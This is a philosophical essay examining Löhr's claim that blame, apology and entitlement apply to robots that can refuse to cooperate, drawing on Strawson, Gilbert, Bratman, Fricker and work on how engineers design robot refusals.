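# Blame, apology and entitlement with robots that can refuse to cooperate

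## What blame, apology and entitlement involve between people

People who live and work together hold one another to account. They blame, criticise and praise each other, apologise, make excuses, and say that one person owes another something or that somebody was not entitled to do what he did. The words they use for this form an interpersonal normative vocabulary. It is interpersonal because it concerns dealings between one party and another, and normative because it concerns what people ought to do and may ask of each other, rather than what they will probably do.

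In *Robot rights in joint action*, the philosopher Guido Löhr (2022) argued that words like "blame", "apology" and "entitlement" can apply correctly even to a robot that feels nothing, as long as it can answer criticism and refuse to cooperate. He was concerned with the small entitlements of shared activity, such as a cook's claim that his partner not use too much salt, rather than with whether robots should vote, marry or have human rights. Judging his proposal requires knowing what blame, apology and entitlement involve between people, and philosophers disagree about parts of that too.

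### Resentment, and what disarms it

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) starts from the commonplace that people care a great deal about what others intend towards them, as well as what others do to them. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt brings a kind of resentment that the accident does not. Sometimes, as with a deliberate insult, the attitude is nearly the whole of the injury. Gratitude also depends on intention. You may be glad of a benefit that was a side effect of someone's own plans, but you have no reason to be grateful to him for it.

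Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar attitudes reactive attitudes, because they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, her book on his lecture, Pamela Hieronymi describes a reactive attitude as x's reaction to what x believes about the quality of y's will towards z. In resentment, x and z are the same person, because I resent your attitude towards me. In indignation, x reacts on behalf of somebody else. In guilt, x and y are the same person, because I react to my own ill will or carelessness towards another. Hieronymi contrasts these with frustration, relief and disappointment, which a person can feel about something like a late train.

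Strawson held that the reactive attitudes rest on a demand for some degree of good will or regard from the people we deal with. We expect more of it from a friend than from a passer-by, and we feel resentment when it is missing. He explains asking for forgiveness, which is close to apology, in the same terms. The person who asks admits to having shown an attitude that the other might properly resent, and repudiates it for the future. The person who forgives accepts the repudiation and gives up the resentment. On this account, an apology includes something like a signal that behaviour will change, but it is much more than that.

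Resentment can be out of place, and Strawson sorted the reasons into two kinds that work very differently. "He didn't mean to", "he hadn't realised" and "he was pushed" are excuses. Someone who accepts one of them goes on regarding the other person as fully responsible in general, and concludes only that this injury did not express the ill will it seemed to express. Pleas such as "he's only a child", or that someone is in the grip of a delusion, ask for something else. They invite us to stop making the ordinary demand of this person at all, for a time or for good. (Strawson put "he wasn't himself" in this company too, as a milder case, and he admitted that he was working with crude dichotomies.)

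When the demand lapses, we take up what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. In the participant attitude, we deal with him as a party to a relationship, and so can feel resentment and gratitude toward him. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but Strawson thought that it excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. He also thought that someone who takes it wholly can fight with the other person but not quarrel with him, and can talk and even negotiate with him but at most pretend to reason with him. The point about negotiation matters for what follows, because it implies that two parties could bargain over terms while neither held the other to account in Strawson's sense.

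We sometimes take this detached view of ordinary adults too, out of curiosity or as a rest from what Strawson called the strains of involvement. He doubted that anyone could keep it up for long. So the view someone takes of a person is a poor guide to whether it is appropriate to resent that person. A tired mother may see her grown son as a problem to manage, for example, when he still owes her an apology.

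### Duties owed to someone

Resentment usually comes with the thought "you wronged me", which is more specific than "you did something wrong". The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, supplied the tools for stating the difference. He thought that lawyers used the one word "right" for several distinct relations, and he set these out in pairs. Two of the relations are enough for present purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005) defines them roughly as follows:

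- A has a *claim* that B do x if and only if B has a duty to A to do x (B owes it to A to do x).
- A has a *privilege* to do x if and only if A has no duty not to do x.

Being "entitled" to something can mean having a claim, which is about what somebody else must do, or a privilege, which is about what the holder may do. An employee has a claim that her employer pay her wages, while someone who finds a shell on the beach has a privilege to pick it up. Much confusion about who is entitled to what comes from switching between these meanings.

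A directed duty is one that a person owes to a particular party, who has a matching claim and may complain if the person breaks the duty. Other duties seem to have no such direction. Löhr's examples are the duty to pay tax, which he does not owe to any particular person at the tax office, and the duty not to torture puppies, which he says he owes to no one in particular. One could object that a taxpayer owes the money to the state, and many people would say that the torturer wrongs the puppy. But the distinction doesn't depend on these examples. If a colleague breaks a promise to you, we may both think badly of him, but you, unlike me, can let him off or complain that he let you down.

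Löhr treats privileges as directed too. In his version, A has a privilege against B to do x when A has no duty *to B* not to do it. A walker who tramples a rare orchid in a meadow may be doing something wrong, and so have no privilege in the encyclopedia's sense. But he may have no duty to the stranger on the path behind him to spare it, in which case he has a privilege against her in Löhr's sense. Löhr's version fits cooperation, where the question is nearly always what one partner owes the other.

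### Two people out for a walk

A joint action is an activity that people carry out together towards a common goal, such as moving a piano or building a house. In *Walking Together*, Margaret Gilbert (1990) uses a simple case to ask what makes an action joint. Sue is walking along a road and Jack is walking a foot away from her. This is not enough for them to be walking together. It is still not enough if each privately hopes that they will keep walking side by side, since each may think the other would rather be alone. Gilbert then supposes that each knows about the other's wish, and knows that the other knows.

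Gilbert argued that walking together takes more than each person knowing that the other wants their company. If Jack and Sue are out on a walk together and Jack draws ahead without noticing, Sue is entitled to rebuke him mildly, by calling out "Jack!" with some impatience or telling him that he is going to have to slow down. Gilbert inferred that Jack has an obligation to notice and to do something about it, such as slowing down or asking whether Sue is tired. If they merely knew of each other's wishes, they would have no such entitlement or obligation, and Sue might want to call out but feel that it was not her place. Gilbert thought that this would remain so even if each had solemnly announced the goal of walking in the other's company.

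Gilbert thinks a brief exchange is enough to commit two people to walking together. Jack asks whether Sue would mind if he joined her, and Sue says that it would be nice. Each has then expressed a readiness to take on the goal jointly, and together they form what Gilbert calls a plural subject, a pool of wills dedicated, as one, to the goal. Their commitments take effect at the same moment and depend on each other, and neither walker can cancel them alone. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) still holds that each party needs the agreement of the rest to leave early.

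Löhr retells Gilbert's story with walkers named Arnold and Anita, and suggests that when Arnold walks so fast that Anita can hardly keep up, she may also have a claim to an apology or an excuse. In Hohfeld's terms, "Arnold was not entitled to walk so fast" denies that he had a privilege against Anita to do so. This means that he had a duty to her not to walk so fast, and that she had a claim that he not do it. Once he has broken that duty, he can respond in either of the ways Strawson described. He can offer the excuse that he hadn't noticed, or he can admit the fault and apologise.

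Praise presupposes that someone did more than duty required, whereas criticism presupposes that they failed to meet a duty. When Anita chops the onions unusually fine and Arnold praises her, Löhr takes this to presuppose that she had no duty to him to chop them so well. That seems right for this example, but it can't explain all praise, since people also praise a child for doing no more than she was told.

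### Where the obligation comes from

Gilbert thought that Jack had an obligation because he and his companion were walking together. Prudence doesn't explain the obligation, because although it might well be prudent for Jack to slow down if he wants company, imprudence wouldn't give anyone else a right to tell him off. Nor did she think the obligation was moral, because people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for a walk together and recognise what they owed each other on it.

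Michael Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, accepted that mutual obligations are extremely common where people act together, but denied that acting together creates them. He thought that they are normally familiar moral obligations, which arise because one person has given another an assurance, made a promise or invited reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Shared Agency* traces this part of his view to T. M. Scanlon's principle that people should live up to the expectations they have intentionally created in others about what they will do. If Bratman is right, people should be able to act together without these obligations when no such assurances have been given. His examples include two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing a duet after each has told the other "no obligations", and a person who coerces another into a shared activity.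 In a further example, two people carry out an atrocity together, and one insists that the other may not stop without his permission. Bratman regarded that kind of demand as bluff.

If one of the singers falls silent halfway through, the other may be surprised, but in Bratman's view she has no grounds for complaint, because her partner has disappointed an expectation without violating an entitlement. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) draws much the same distinction. If a friend who always orders beer orders water instead, you are merely surprised. If you expect a friend to give up his subway seat to an older passenger and he doesn't, you may feel entitled to reproach him.

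Gilbert answers the atrocity case by saying that the partners still have obligations, but not moral ones, even if they joined under coercion. Many philosophers find this too strong, especially the idea that nobody may withdraw without the others' agreement. Some also worry that her basic notion of joint commitment redescribes the obligations without explaining them. The singers seem to me the hardest case for her. One could reply on her behalf that there would be no point in saying "no obligations" unless singing together ordinarily brought some. But Bratman can explain that just as well, since singing together ordinarily brings assurances.

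Gilbert and Bratman agree that on an ordinary walk together, Sue may object and Jack ought to slow down. They disagree about what she needs in order to object. Gilbert says she needs a joint commitment, while Bratman says she needs some ordinary moral ground, such as an assurance. Bratman adds that people share intentions in order to coordinate, and that holding each other accountable supports this coordination but is not its purpose.

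### Three questions about warrant

If a woman says that a robot owes her an apology, and a friend asks whether she is warranted in saying so, the friend could mean quite different things.

Researchers can find out by observation whether people talk to and about robots in terms of blame, apology and entitlement, and mean it. Even if people do, many questions remain open. Arto Laitinen, a philosopher at the University of Tampere, has explored the idea that people can have genuine normative expectations of social robots and would still make a category mistake if they treated a robot fully as a person.

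Someone may also wonder whether talk of blame and apology with robots is useful. Fernandez Castro and colleagues sketched a design, not yet built, for a robot that guides museum visitors. If the robot goes too fast and the visitor calls "wait for me!", it would recognise the protest, apologise and then adjust its speed. They expect such repairs to keep the shared task going. The repairs might work well whether or not the robot ever owed the visitor anything.

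The last possibility is that he wants to know whether what she says is true. Apologies and rebukes are not themselves true or false, but they presuppose claims that are, such as that one party had a duty to the other and broke it. Even among people, blame can be useful but mistaken, as when a coach gets a better second half out of a defender by blaming him for a goal that was the goalkeeper's fault. Someone who dismisses the woman's complaint with "it's only a machine" is making the same kind of plea as "he's only a child". Both pleas deny that the demand applies, rather than offering an excuse for failing to meet it.

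Strawson's lecture bears on how different usefulness and truth are as grounds for blame. He was asking whether blame could survive determinism, roughly the doctrine that earlier causes fix everything anyone does. Some philosophers defended blame on the ground that it regulates behaviour effectively. Strawson has their opponent reply that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as we understand it, and he accepts that the reply identifies a real gap in their defence. Yet he also held that the practice as a whole is not open to review, and that if people could choose whether to keep it, they could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. Victoria McGeer (2014) reads his position as avowedly consequentialist, meaning that it justifies the practice at least partly by its effects. Even if she is right, individual cases within the practice are open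 to review, and they are decided by the facts of the case, such as whether the person blamed was pushed.

Löhr says that we feel comfortable describing dealings with a sufficiently sophisticated robot in normative terms, and that doing so is appropriate because the terms serve the same function there as between people. In a note he also says that robots "really can have these rights", which is a claim about truth. His argument depends mostly on the inference from the function of the words to the truth of what people say with them.

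## The argument that these words keep their function with a robot

Löhr tells a series of stories about Arnold and Anita, who hike, cook, play chess and build a house together. He first describes both of them as human, and then asks what would change if Anita were a robot. The stories support an argument about language, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People who act together use criticism to tell a partner their conditions for cooperating. They use praise to encourage the partner, and apologies and excuses to signal that they are ready to meet the partner's conditions.
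2. What primarily determines whether someone uses such words correctly is the function of the words in discourse, which also explains why the words have survived. (This is the function premise.)
3. The words have the same function when the partner is a robot that can weigh reasons, answer criticism and refuse to cooperate, even if it feels nothing.
4. So someone who uses the words in dealing with such a robot does not misapply them.
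5. Criticism, praise and apology presuppose duties and entitlements.
6. So we are justified in ascribing these duties and entitlements to the robot and to the people who work with it.

Löhr calls a robot of this kind a cooperob. In 2022 he thought that none might exist yet, but that they probably would soon. A cooperob does more than advise. If Arnold keeps buying the wrong wood for the house, the robot Anita tells him that another kind would be better and that she will abandon the project. Löhr thinks that the vocabulary of blame, apology and entitlement would have no function if the robot couldn't refuse. If a machine did whatever Arnold told it to, he would have no need to give it reasons or apologise to it, since neither would change what it did.

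He does not require that a robot can take part in joint action in the full sense. Readers who doubt that robots can share goals or intentions may think instead of a "proto cooperation", such as playing tennis with a robot. This makes the argument easier to accept at first, but also makes it depend more on the function premise. If a robot and its partner have neither Gilbert's joint commitment nor the moral grounds that Bratman relied on, only the function of the words supports the claim that they owe each other anything.

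### From human Anita to robot Anita

Löhr approaches the robot in stages. He first supposes that Anita is a biological human who behaves as before but has no conscious experience. Philosophers call such a being a zombie, and Löhr takes the idea from David Chalmers. He thinks that, at first sight, zombie Anita would still have a claim to an apology if Arnold acted irresponsibly, and Arnold still could not legitimately cheat her at chess. He adds that praise and criticism would still have their usual effects on her.

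These words would have their usual effects by stipulation, since she behaves exactly as human Anita does, but people will dispute her entitlement. Someone who thinks that only a being with experiences can have a claim on anybody will say that Arnold owes the zombie nothing, although nobody could expect him to know it. It is also hard to keep in mind that she has no experiences, because a reader who imagines her waiting in the rain for Arnold will tend to imagine her getting fed up.

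Still, the zombie case shows that in ordinary cooperation we complain and apologise without first establishing that the other person has experiences. One could answer that we don't check because we already assume they do.

Löhr then supposes that Anita acts just like an ordinary human being but is a robot, and asks why we should deny the robot what we grant the zombie. The two behave alike and neither feels anything, so anyone who treats them differently would have to appeal to something like what they are made of or how they came about. But someone who is sure that robots have no claims can just as well conclude from the comparison that zombies have none either.

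In the human version of the hike, Arnold gets too tired to go on and walks off without telling Anita. She is entitled at least to know that he is leaving, and to an explanation or an apology when they next meet. Löhr agrees that it makes little sense to say the same of a simple robot that merely accompanies Arnold. At most, Arnold owes it to the company that lent him the robot to return it undamaged.

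Now suppose Anita is a cooperob. She isn't angry with Arnold, and she won't be bored on the way back to her station. But he has violated one of her conditions for cooperating, so she criticises him and will refuse to keep cooperating if he doesn't meet it. Löhr thinks the condition is sensible, because it probably helps them cooperate and makes her less likely to get lost or damaged. He concludes that words like "entitlement" fit the case, as long as the professional relationship between Arnold and Anita is similar enough to one between people.

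The robot that acted just like a human being is now more obviously artificial, with a station to return to and a replacement cost. Arnold still seems to have behaved badly, since he wrecked a plan without a word, but the intuition that he wronged Anita is much less secure. A human Anita might have been frightened that he had fallen, or have given up her Saturday for the hike. A reader who still feels that robot Anita has a complaint may be picturing a person left alone on a mountain.

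In Löhr's defence, human Anita's claim doesn't seem to depend on how she feels. If she had found Arnold tiresome all morning and been delighted to discover that he had gone, he still should have told her, and she could still say so. So a partner can have a claim without being upset at the time, but it doesn't follow that a partner who could never be upset would have one.

### How much Löhr claims

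Löhr says only that the function premise is "at least not implausible", and that this is enough to make the idea of robot rights somewhat plausible. He doesn't argue that the premise is true, so a critic who merely casts doubt on it hasn't refuted him. But his conclusion is conditional on a premise nobody has defended, which makes it weaker than his remark elsewhere that robots really can have these rights.

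The entitlements he has in mind hold only within the joint activity and don't even include a right not to be harmed. He evidently also means that the owner keeps the robot as property and may turn it off. In the sentence as printed, he literally declines to say this, but the context makes his meaning fairly clear. The owner remains responsible if the robot breaks other people's things.

Löhr sometimes says that the words serve *the same* function with robots, and sometimes only that they serve *some of the same* functions. The weaker claim is much easier to accept, but it supports less, because two things can share some functions and still differ in others.

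### Whether a word's function settles its correct use

The obvious difficulty with the function premise is that a claim can be useful without being true, as it was when the coach blamed his defender. A "Beware of the dog" sign keeps burglars away even if there is no dog. A sugar pill may relieve a headache, as aspirin does, without being aspirin.

Jefferson (2026) gives a moral example in a draft paper, *Working out how blame works*. Suppose that Miss Watson, in *Huckleberry Finn*, blames Huck for helping Jim, whom she holds as a slave, to escape, because, as she sees it, Huck has deprived her of her property. She doesn't do this in the novel, but Huck expects it. Her blame would reinforce her society's norms, and many philosophers think the purpose of blame is to reinforce norms. She would still be mistaken, because Huck has done nothing wrong.

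In a dissertation on how to assess concepts, Kazankov defines a concept's function almost as Löhr does, as the actual, potential or perceived effects that lead a group to keep using an expression. If perceived effects count, an expression can have a function in this sense without achieving anything. For example, people might keep talking about the evil eye because they believe doing so protects their children.

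Löhr could reply that he is explaining why a word survives in general use, not what a single utterance achieves. "Dog" has survived because people mostly use it for dogs, and the sign works only because they do. On this reading, a word's function explains the rules for using it, and the facts of the case decide whether a speaker has followed them. This view is more plausible, but it establishes less about robots. If "entitled" helps people coordinate because they mostly use it for those who have claims, we need to know what it takes to have a claim before we can say whether a robot has one.

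He would do better to say that "entitled" is like "clock". Anything that keeps and shows the time is a clock, whether it runs on a spring, a quartz crystal or dripping water. "Aspirin" isn't defined by what it does, which is why the sugar pill doesn't count. If being entitled to something in a joint activity just is having a certain place in the exchange of demands, excuses and refusals, then a robot can have that place. Its lack of feelings would not be an objection, just as a water clock's lack of a spring doesn't stop it from being a clock.

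Löhr supports treating "entitled" in this way by pointing out that we can easily imagine societies with no concept of consciousness that still rely on a rich normative vocabulary. This suggests that people can use the words competently without thinking about consciousness. But speakers may use a word well in ordinary cases and know little about what makes it apply. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anybody knew about atomic structure, and fool's gold wasn't gold then either.

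Jefferson distinguishes three aims philosophers may have when they discuss the function of blame: to explain why people blame, to define blame as whatever has a certain function, or to justify blame by its effects. Löhr's remark that normative words survive cultural evolution because of their functions is an explanation, but treating "entitled" like "clock" requires defining the word by its function. Jefferson points out that a functional explanation need not provide such a definition.

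Evolutionary explanations of this kind also depend on the past, because they define a thing's function as the effects that led to its survival. Words like "blame" and "apology" survived among people, who could be hurt as well as refuse to cooperate. Nobody knows whether the words would have caught on among partners who could only refuse.

In *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, the American philosopher Amie Thomasson distinguishes descriptive work on concepts, such as Strawson's, from normative work, which is about the concepts we ought to use. In the abstract to a translation of the paper, *Um método pragmático para o trabalho conceitual normativo* (2025), she says the core of her method for normative work is understanding concepts by their function. This would help someone argue that we *should* extend "owe" and "entitled" to cooperobs because of what the extended words would do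 for us. Löhr, however, claims that people who talked to cooperobs in this way would be using their existing words correctly.

*The Authority of Pragmatic Conceptual Analysis* contains an argument that might connect the two claims. Its first premise is that we have practical and epistemic reasons to adopt the meanings that an analysis of a concept's usefulness recommends, even if we think this changes what our words mean. Its second is that these reasons also bear on how we ought to understand meaning itself. The conclusion is that once we understand meaning as we ought to, we should think the word already had the recommended meaning.

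If this is right, a good enough case for extending the vocabulary to cooperobs would show that it already covers them. But the case would have to weigh the drawbacks of extending it against the benefits. According to *Robots to Blame?*, a conference paper on social robots, blaming robots is morally wrong and also fails the rational constraints on blame. One could also reject the inference from how we ought to think of a word's meaning to what the word means. The argument is probably the best support for the function premise, but the premise is still open to doubt.

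### Whether blame is for coordination or for remorse

We can't use the function premise until we know what the function is. *Truth and Ethics in a Pragmatist Functional Metaphysics*, a paper on Thomasson's later work, treats how to identify functions as the most pressing question for philosophers who take this approach. Whether the function of blame carries over to a robot depends a good deal on how we identify that function.

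Suppose your neighbours promise to walk your dog while you are away for the weekend, but don't. When you get back, you ask how they could neglect him like that. Miranda Fricker argues in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) that the point of blaming them is to make them feel remorse, by which she means a pained perception of the wrong they have done. Remorse brings their understanding of what happened closer to yours. She contrasts remorse with the regret of neighbours who wish they had walked the dog only because you now refuse to water their plants.

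A cooperob gets its way by withholding cooperation until the other party meets its conditions, which is much like refusing to water the plants. If the function of blame is coordination, it is enough for the neighbours to regret what happened to the plants, since they will presumably walk the dog next time. On Fricker's view, however, blame that produces only this regret has failed in its purpose. She agrees that we typically blame people to improve their behaviour, but she thinks the improvement should come from their seeing what was wrong.

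Fricker's account leaves room for a robot that blames. She thinks that bringing someone to remorse is the aim of blame as a type of speech act, and that the person who blames need not have this aim in mind. She also thinks that blame can be dispassionate, as when somebody listening to the news blames the management for a French lorry drivers' strike without caring much about it. In a later draft, *Minimalist Blame* (Fricker, 2025), she argues that the blame we communicate to a wrongdoer requires an accusatory finding of fault but no particular feeling. A robot that accused Arnold of leaving without a word might meet this standard, and Arnold is capable of remorse.

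But Arnold can feel remorse in Fricker's sense only if there is a wrong for him to perceive. She says that someone who is not blameworthy could not come to feel remorse by correctly understanding what he had done. If walking off did not wrong the robot, then the robot's blame could not achieve its purpose, even if Arnold promptly changed his behaviour. So if we accept her account of the function, we have to establish first that Arnold wronged the robot, and cannot infer this from blame's effect on his behaviour.

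When Arnold blames the robot, the difficulty is instead that a robot that feels nothing can't have a *pained* perception of anything. It might still come to represent what it did as a wrong to Arnold and give more weight to his interests in future. This would be some of the alignment that Fricker wants, without the remorse that she thinks leads us to it. It would also be more than we can expect of Fricker's slow laptops and blunt knives, which she says are responsible for bad results only in that they cause them.

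Blame may have other functions, some of which carry over to machines too easily for Löhr's purposes. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest, discuss among themselves what is wrong with such driving, and show others which norms they are committed to. They can do this even if the car understands none of it, just as we can condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to extend blame to AI systems, though other reasons might outweigh it. They treat whether the systems are blameworthy as a separate question.

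If these are functions of blame, and function determines correct use, then people can correctly blame a car that cannot refuse anything, and Löhr's central condition is unnecessary. He could answer that coordination between partners is the primary function and that protest is a by-product. But he would need a reason for this ranking, and he mostly relies on examples in which coordination is what matters.

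A better answer starts from the variety of aims that blame can have. Wang (2021), in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, argues that the plausible view that blame has several aims is a problem for arguments that rely on only one. He thinks the most promising remedy is to tie the function of blame to the context. This suits Löhr, whose claim is only about joint activities. You may want remorse from a friend who has betrayed you, but when someone carrying a piano with you goes too fast, you want him to slow down, and it would be strange to insist that he feel pained by the wrong he did.

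Evidence about the effects of blame may also support Löhr. Jefferson reports that David Brink and Dana Nelkin object to Fricker's account by citing research on children, which purports to show that blame gives them external motives for behaving well and interferes with moral ones. If blame in general worked this way, its effects would often be closer to what Löhr describes than to what Fricker hopes for. Fricker now says explicitly that blame *should* bring people to see the wrong, but that it often does something else. Löhr's premise is about the functions that explain why words survive, so Fricker's ideal might be correct and still not be the function his premise requires.

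But even if blame arose because it helped people cooperate, its purpose now could be different. According to Jefferson, McGeer holds that angry blame began as a signal of commitment to norms and helped make large-scale cooperation possible. On this account, people later made blame more demanding, using it to challenge wrongdoers to reflect on what they did and take responsibility for it.

A harder problem for the idea that blame is for coordination is that people can coordinate without it. Arnold might know exactly how robot Anita's conditions work, think he did nothing wrong, and say sorry to get his hiking partner back. They would coordinate smoothly, but Arnold would be bargaining, and Strawson thought we can bargain even with someone towards whom we take a wholly objective attitude. If we only wanted to announce terms and respond to other people's, the vocabulary of offers and threats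 would be enough. This leaves unexplained why we also have words like "blame".

Jefferson discusses an argument by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2021) that suggests one answer. Queloz accepts that blame functions to bring people's norms into line, but he thinks it can do this only if the people involved justify it by the wrongness of the act, not by its useful effects. Jefferson is unconvinced, because those who justify blame by its effects already regard it as a response to wrongdoing, and she sees no reason why people should object to blame that is meant to improve them. She seems right about this. But both of them think of blame as a response to a wrong, which matters for robots because a cooperob that merely enforces its conditions need not be responding to one.

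I think Löhr's best reply is that coordinating with normative words is more efficient than bargaining. Someone who tells Arnold "You should have told me you were leaving" appeals to a standard that he already accepts and that also covers his other hiking partners, so nobody has to negotiate new terms for each hike. A cooperob that can tell justified criticism from unjustified criticism could appeal to the same standard and answer others who do. It would then take part in the practice of giving reasons, as well as having bargaining power. This reply is strong, but it relies on the robot's grasp of reasons at least as much as on its power to refuse.

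### From appropriate criticism to a real entitlement

Löhr argues that if it is appropriate for us and cooperobs to criticise each other, we are justified in ascribing the duties and entitlements that the criticism presupposes. Whether this follows depends on what "appropriate" means.

It may be appropriate to thank a two-year-old for helping with the dishes even when she has only made more work. The thanks presuppose that she helped, and she didn't. If "appropriate" means something like "sensible given the effects", we can't infer from a remark's being appropriate that what it presupposes is true. We can infer this if "appropriate" means that the criticism is warranted, and so that its presuppositions are true, but then showing that it is useful to criticise a robot isn't enough to show that it is appropriate.

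Being unable to talk in any other way would not help the argument either. In a later paper, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr says that if we treat the output of chatbots as communication, we cannot avoid describing it in terms that ascribe commitments and entitlements. He presents this as the source of a new kind of responsibility gap, a situation in which no one seems properly responsible for something.

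Löhr could reply that if everybody is correct to act as if the small entitlements of joint activities exist, then they do exist. When Arnold moves his king three squares, the rules of chess are enough to determine that he isn't entitled to, without any deeper fact about kings or players. Löhr describes entitlements in joint activities as relative to some standard. If people came to accept standards for working with robots that included what robots may demand, a robot's being entitled to something might consist only in its meeting those standards.

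This reply would explain why his argument doesn't require the robot to be conscious, and it fits his modest examples. But the rules of chess don't settle whether Arnold wrongs his opponent by making an illegal move. Someone who cheats against an ordinary chess program breaks the rules, yet hardly anyone would say that he owes the program an apology. A cooperob could protest and refuse to play him again. That gives him a reason to stop, but it is not yet clear that it makes his cheating a wrong *to the robot*.

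In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), the philosopher Seumas Miller raises a related doubt about robots occupying institutional roles alongside people. He argues that institutional rights and duties often depend on moral ones, so a robot that is not a moral agent faces a barrier to having them. Löhr's examples mostly concern partners rather than office-holders, and Gilbert would deny that what partners owe each other is moral. But if Bratman is right that it normally is, Miller's doubt also applies to the partners on the building site and the mountain path.

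Some of the ascriptions may have better grounds than their usefulness. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that some AI systems can show quality of will in their behaviour and can be blameworthy for it. Quality of will is close to what Strawson thought we respond to in resentment. If they are right, Arnold could have a real complaint against a robot partner. It would not follow that the robot could have one against him, since a robot might be at fault for how it treats people even if people could not wrong it.

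The robot's own entitlements also differ in how hard they are to establish. In Löhr's version of Hohfeld's terms, robot Anita has a privilege against Arnold to stop building the house as long as she has no duty to him to continue. This condition is easy to meet, since even a stone has no duties to Arnold. Her claim that he tell her before he leaves the hike is much harder to establish, because it requires him to have a duty *to her* to do so. On Gilbert's account, he would have that duty if a robot can enter into a joint commitment. On Bratman's, he might have it if his "see you at the top" counts as an assurance to the robot and not only to whoever sent it.

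## What a robot's refusal has to be

People say that a car refused to start or that a drawer refuses to close, and nobody thinks the drawer has turned them down. Löhr calls the ability to say no the most important thing a cooperob needs, so he must mean more than a failure to do what somebody wants. It isn't obvious how much more. Suppose Arnold asks the robot Anita to carry a stack of planks up the scaffold, and the planks stay where they are. Any of these things could have happened:

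- *Breakdown.* Anita's battery is flat.
- *Built-in lock.* The manufacturer has set her arms to lift no more than twenty kilos, and the stack weighs thirty.
- *Conditional withdrawal.* Arnold pushed her yesterday, and her program stops her working with anyone who pushes her until he says sorry.
- *Refusal with a stated reason.* She tells Arnold that the scaffold is unsafe and stays where she is, whatever he says next.
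- *Refusal that can be argued with.* She tells him that the scaffold is unsafe. He answers that the inspector tightened it at lunchtime, and she checks the inspector's report and picks up the planks. If he had answered that it was only a short climb, she would have stayed where she was.

A robot with a flat battery hasn't refused anything. The lock on Anita's arms is a less clear case, because it is there for a reason. Studies of how people turn down requests distinguish being unwilling from being unable, and someone who refuses on ethical grounds is usually able but unwilling. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams point out that the two are hard to separate in a robot whose makers have left it unable to act unethically. One way to separate them is to ask whether the robot is responding to the request. Anita's arms would stop at twenty kilos even if nobody had asked her to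 lift anything, so the lock isn't a response to Arnold's request.

Conditional withdrawal depends on who is asking and what he has done, but that doesn't add much by itself, since a ticket barrier also stays shut until someone produces the right ticket. A stated reason doesn't add much either, since a recorded message can include one. The reason a machine gives may also have nothing to do with why it isn't complying. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots may do well to appeal to morality even when a plainer obstacle such as physical inability would have stopped them anyway, so that they don't seem to condone the request. This might be good for the listener's morals, but it would mislead him about what was stopping the robot.

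A robot literally refuses when its refusal can be argued with. To refuse a request is to treat it as a reason to act and decide that other reasons outweigh it. Arnold can tell that the scaffold's condition keeps Anita from climbing it, because she climbs it once he shows her that it is safe but not when he says something irrelevant. A refusal doesn't require anyone to actually argue. A clerk who says no and pulls down the blind has still refused, because he would have understood an argument if he had stayed to hear it.

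Löhr needs robots that can refuse requests. A horse can refuse a fence and nobody can argue with it, but it isn't a counterexample, because it is refusing the fence and not the rider's request. In Löhr's version of the walk, Arnold tells Anita to speed up. If she were a mere tool, she would just go faster. As a cooperob, she can ask why she should use more energy to speed up when Arnold could just as well slow down. Löhr thinks this is a sensible question if, say, they both work for someone who wants them to be quick but also to save energy.

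Even so, when Löhr writes that such robots make "decisions", he puts the word in quotation marks. He evidently wants their choices to respond to reasons, but doesn't want to claim that they deliberate as people do.

### How engineers build a refusal

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, were building simple versions of this several years before Löhr wrote. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, presented early work on a mechanism that lets a robot reject an instruction and explain why. They proposed five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it, which Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, set out roughly as follows:

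1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it, now or normally?
3. Goal priority and timing: can the robot do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does the robot's role in the team oblige it to do this?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any normative principle?

The robot's explanation depends on which condition fails. If it doesn't know how to do something or can't do it, the refusal simply reports that inability, which is useful but hardly controversial. The conditions about obligation and permissibility let the robot refuse things it could do. Briggs and colleagues illustrate the need for these conditions with robots that obey too readily. One follows a stranger down the street because he said "please follow me". Another, asked by a contractor for one more plank, tears one off the neighbour's fence.

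Briggs and colleagues also rewrite Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), in which engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium and it gets stuck between obeying the order and protecting itself. In the new version, Speedy calls back to say that it can't collect the selenium because the vapours there might damage it. The engineer answers that the crew may die without it, and the robot goes ahead. This is the kind of refusal that a person can argue with. Briggs and colleagues think that partners usually start sorting out a misunderstanding by saying no.

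A robot that made only these five checks would not behave like Löhr's cooperob. The checks concern the instruction and the role of the person who gives it, whereas a cooperob also responds to how that person has treated it. If someone who pushed the robot yesterday asks it for a sandwich today, the request passes every check. The robot knows how to make a sandwich, has the time and the bread, and would do nothing wrong by making one. It could refuse only if its obligations to that person depended on how they had behaved in the past. Designers could easily add this, but it would change the purpose of refusing. Briggs and colleagues want a robot to object when someone tells it to walk off a cliff, because that person may have made a mistake or because its teammates or owners may not want to lose it. They don't suggest that it should hold the order against that person afterwards.

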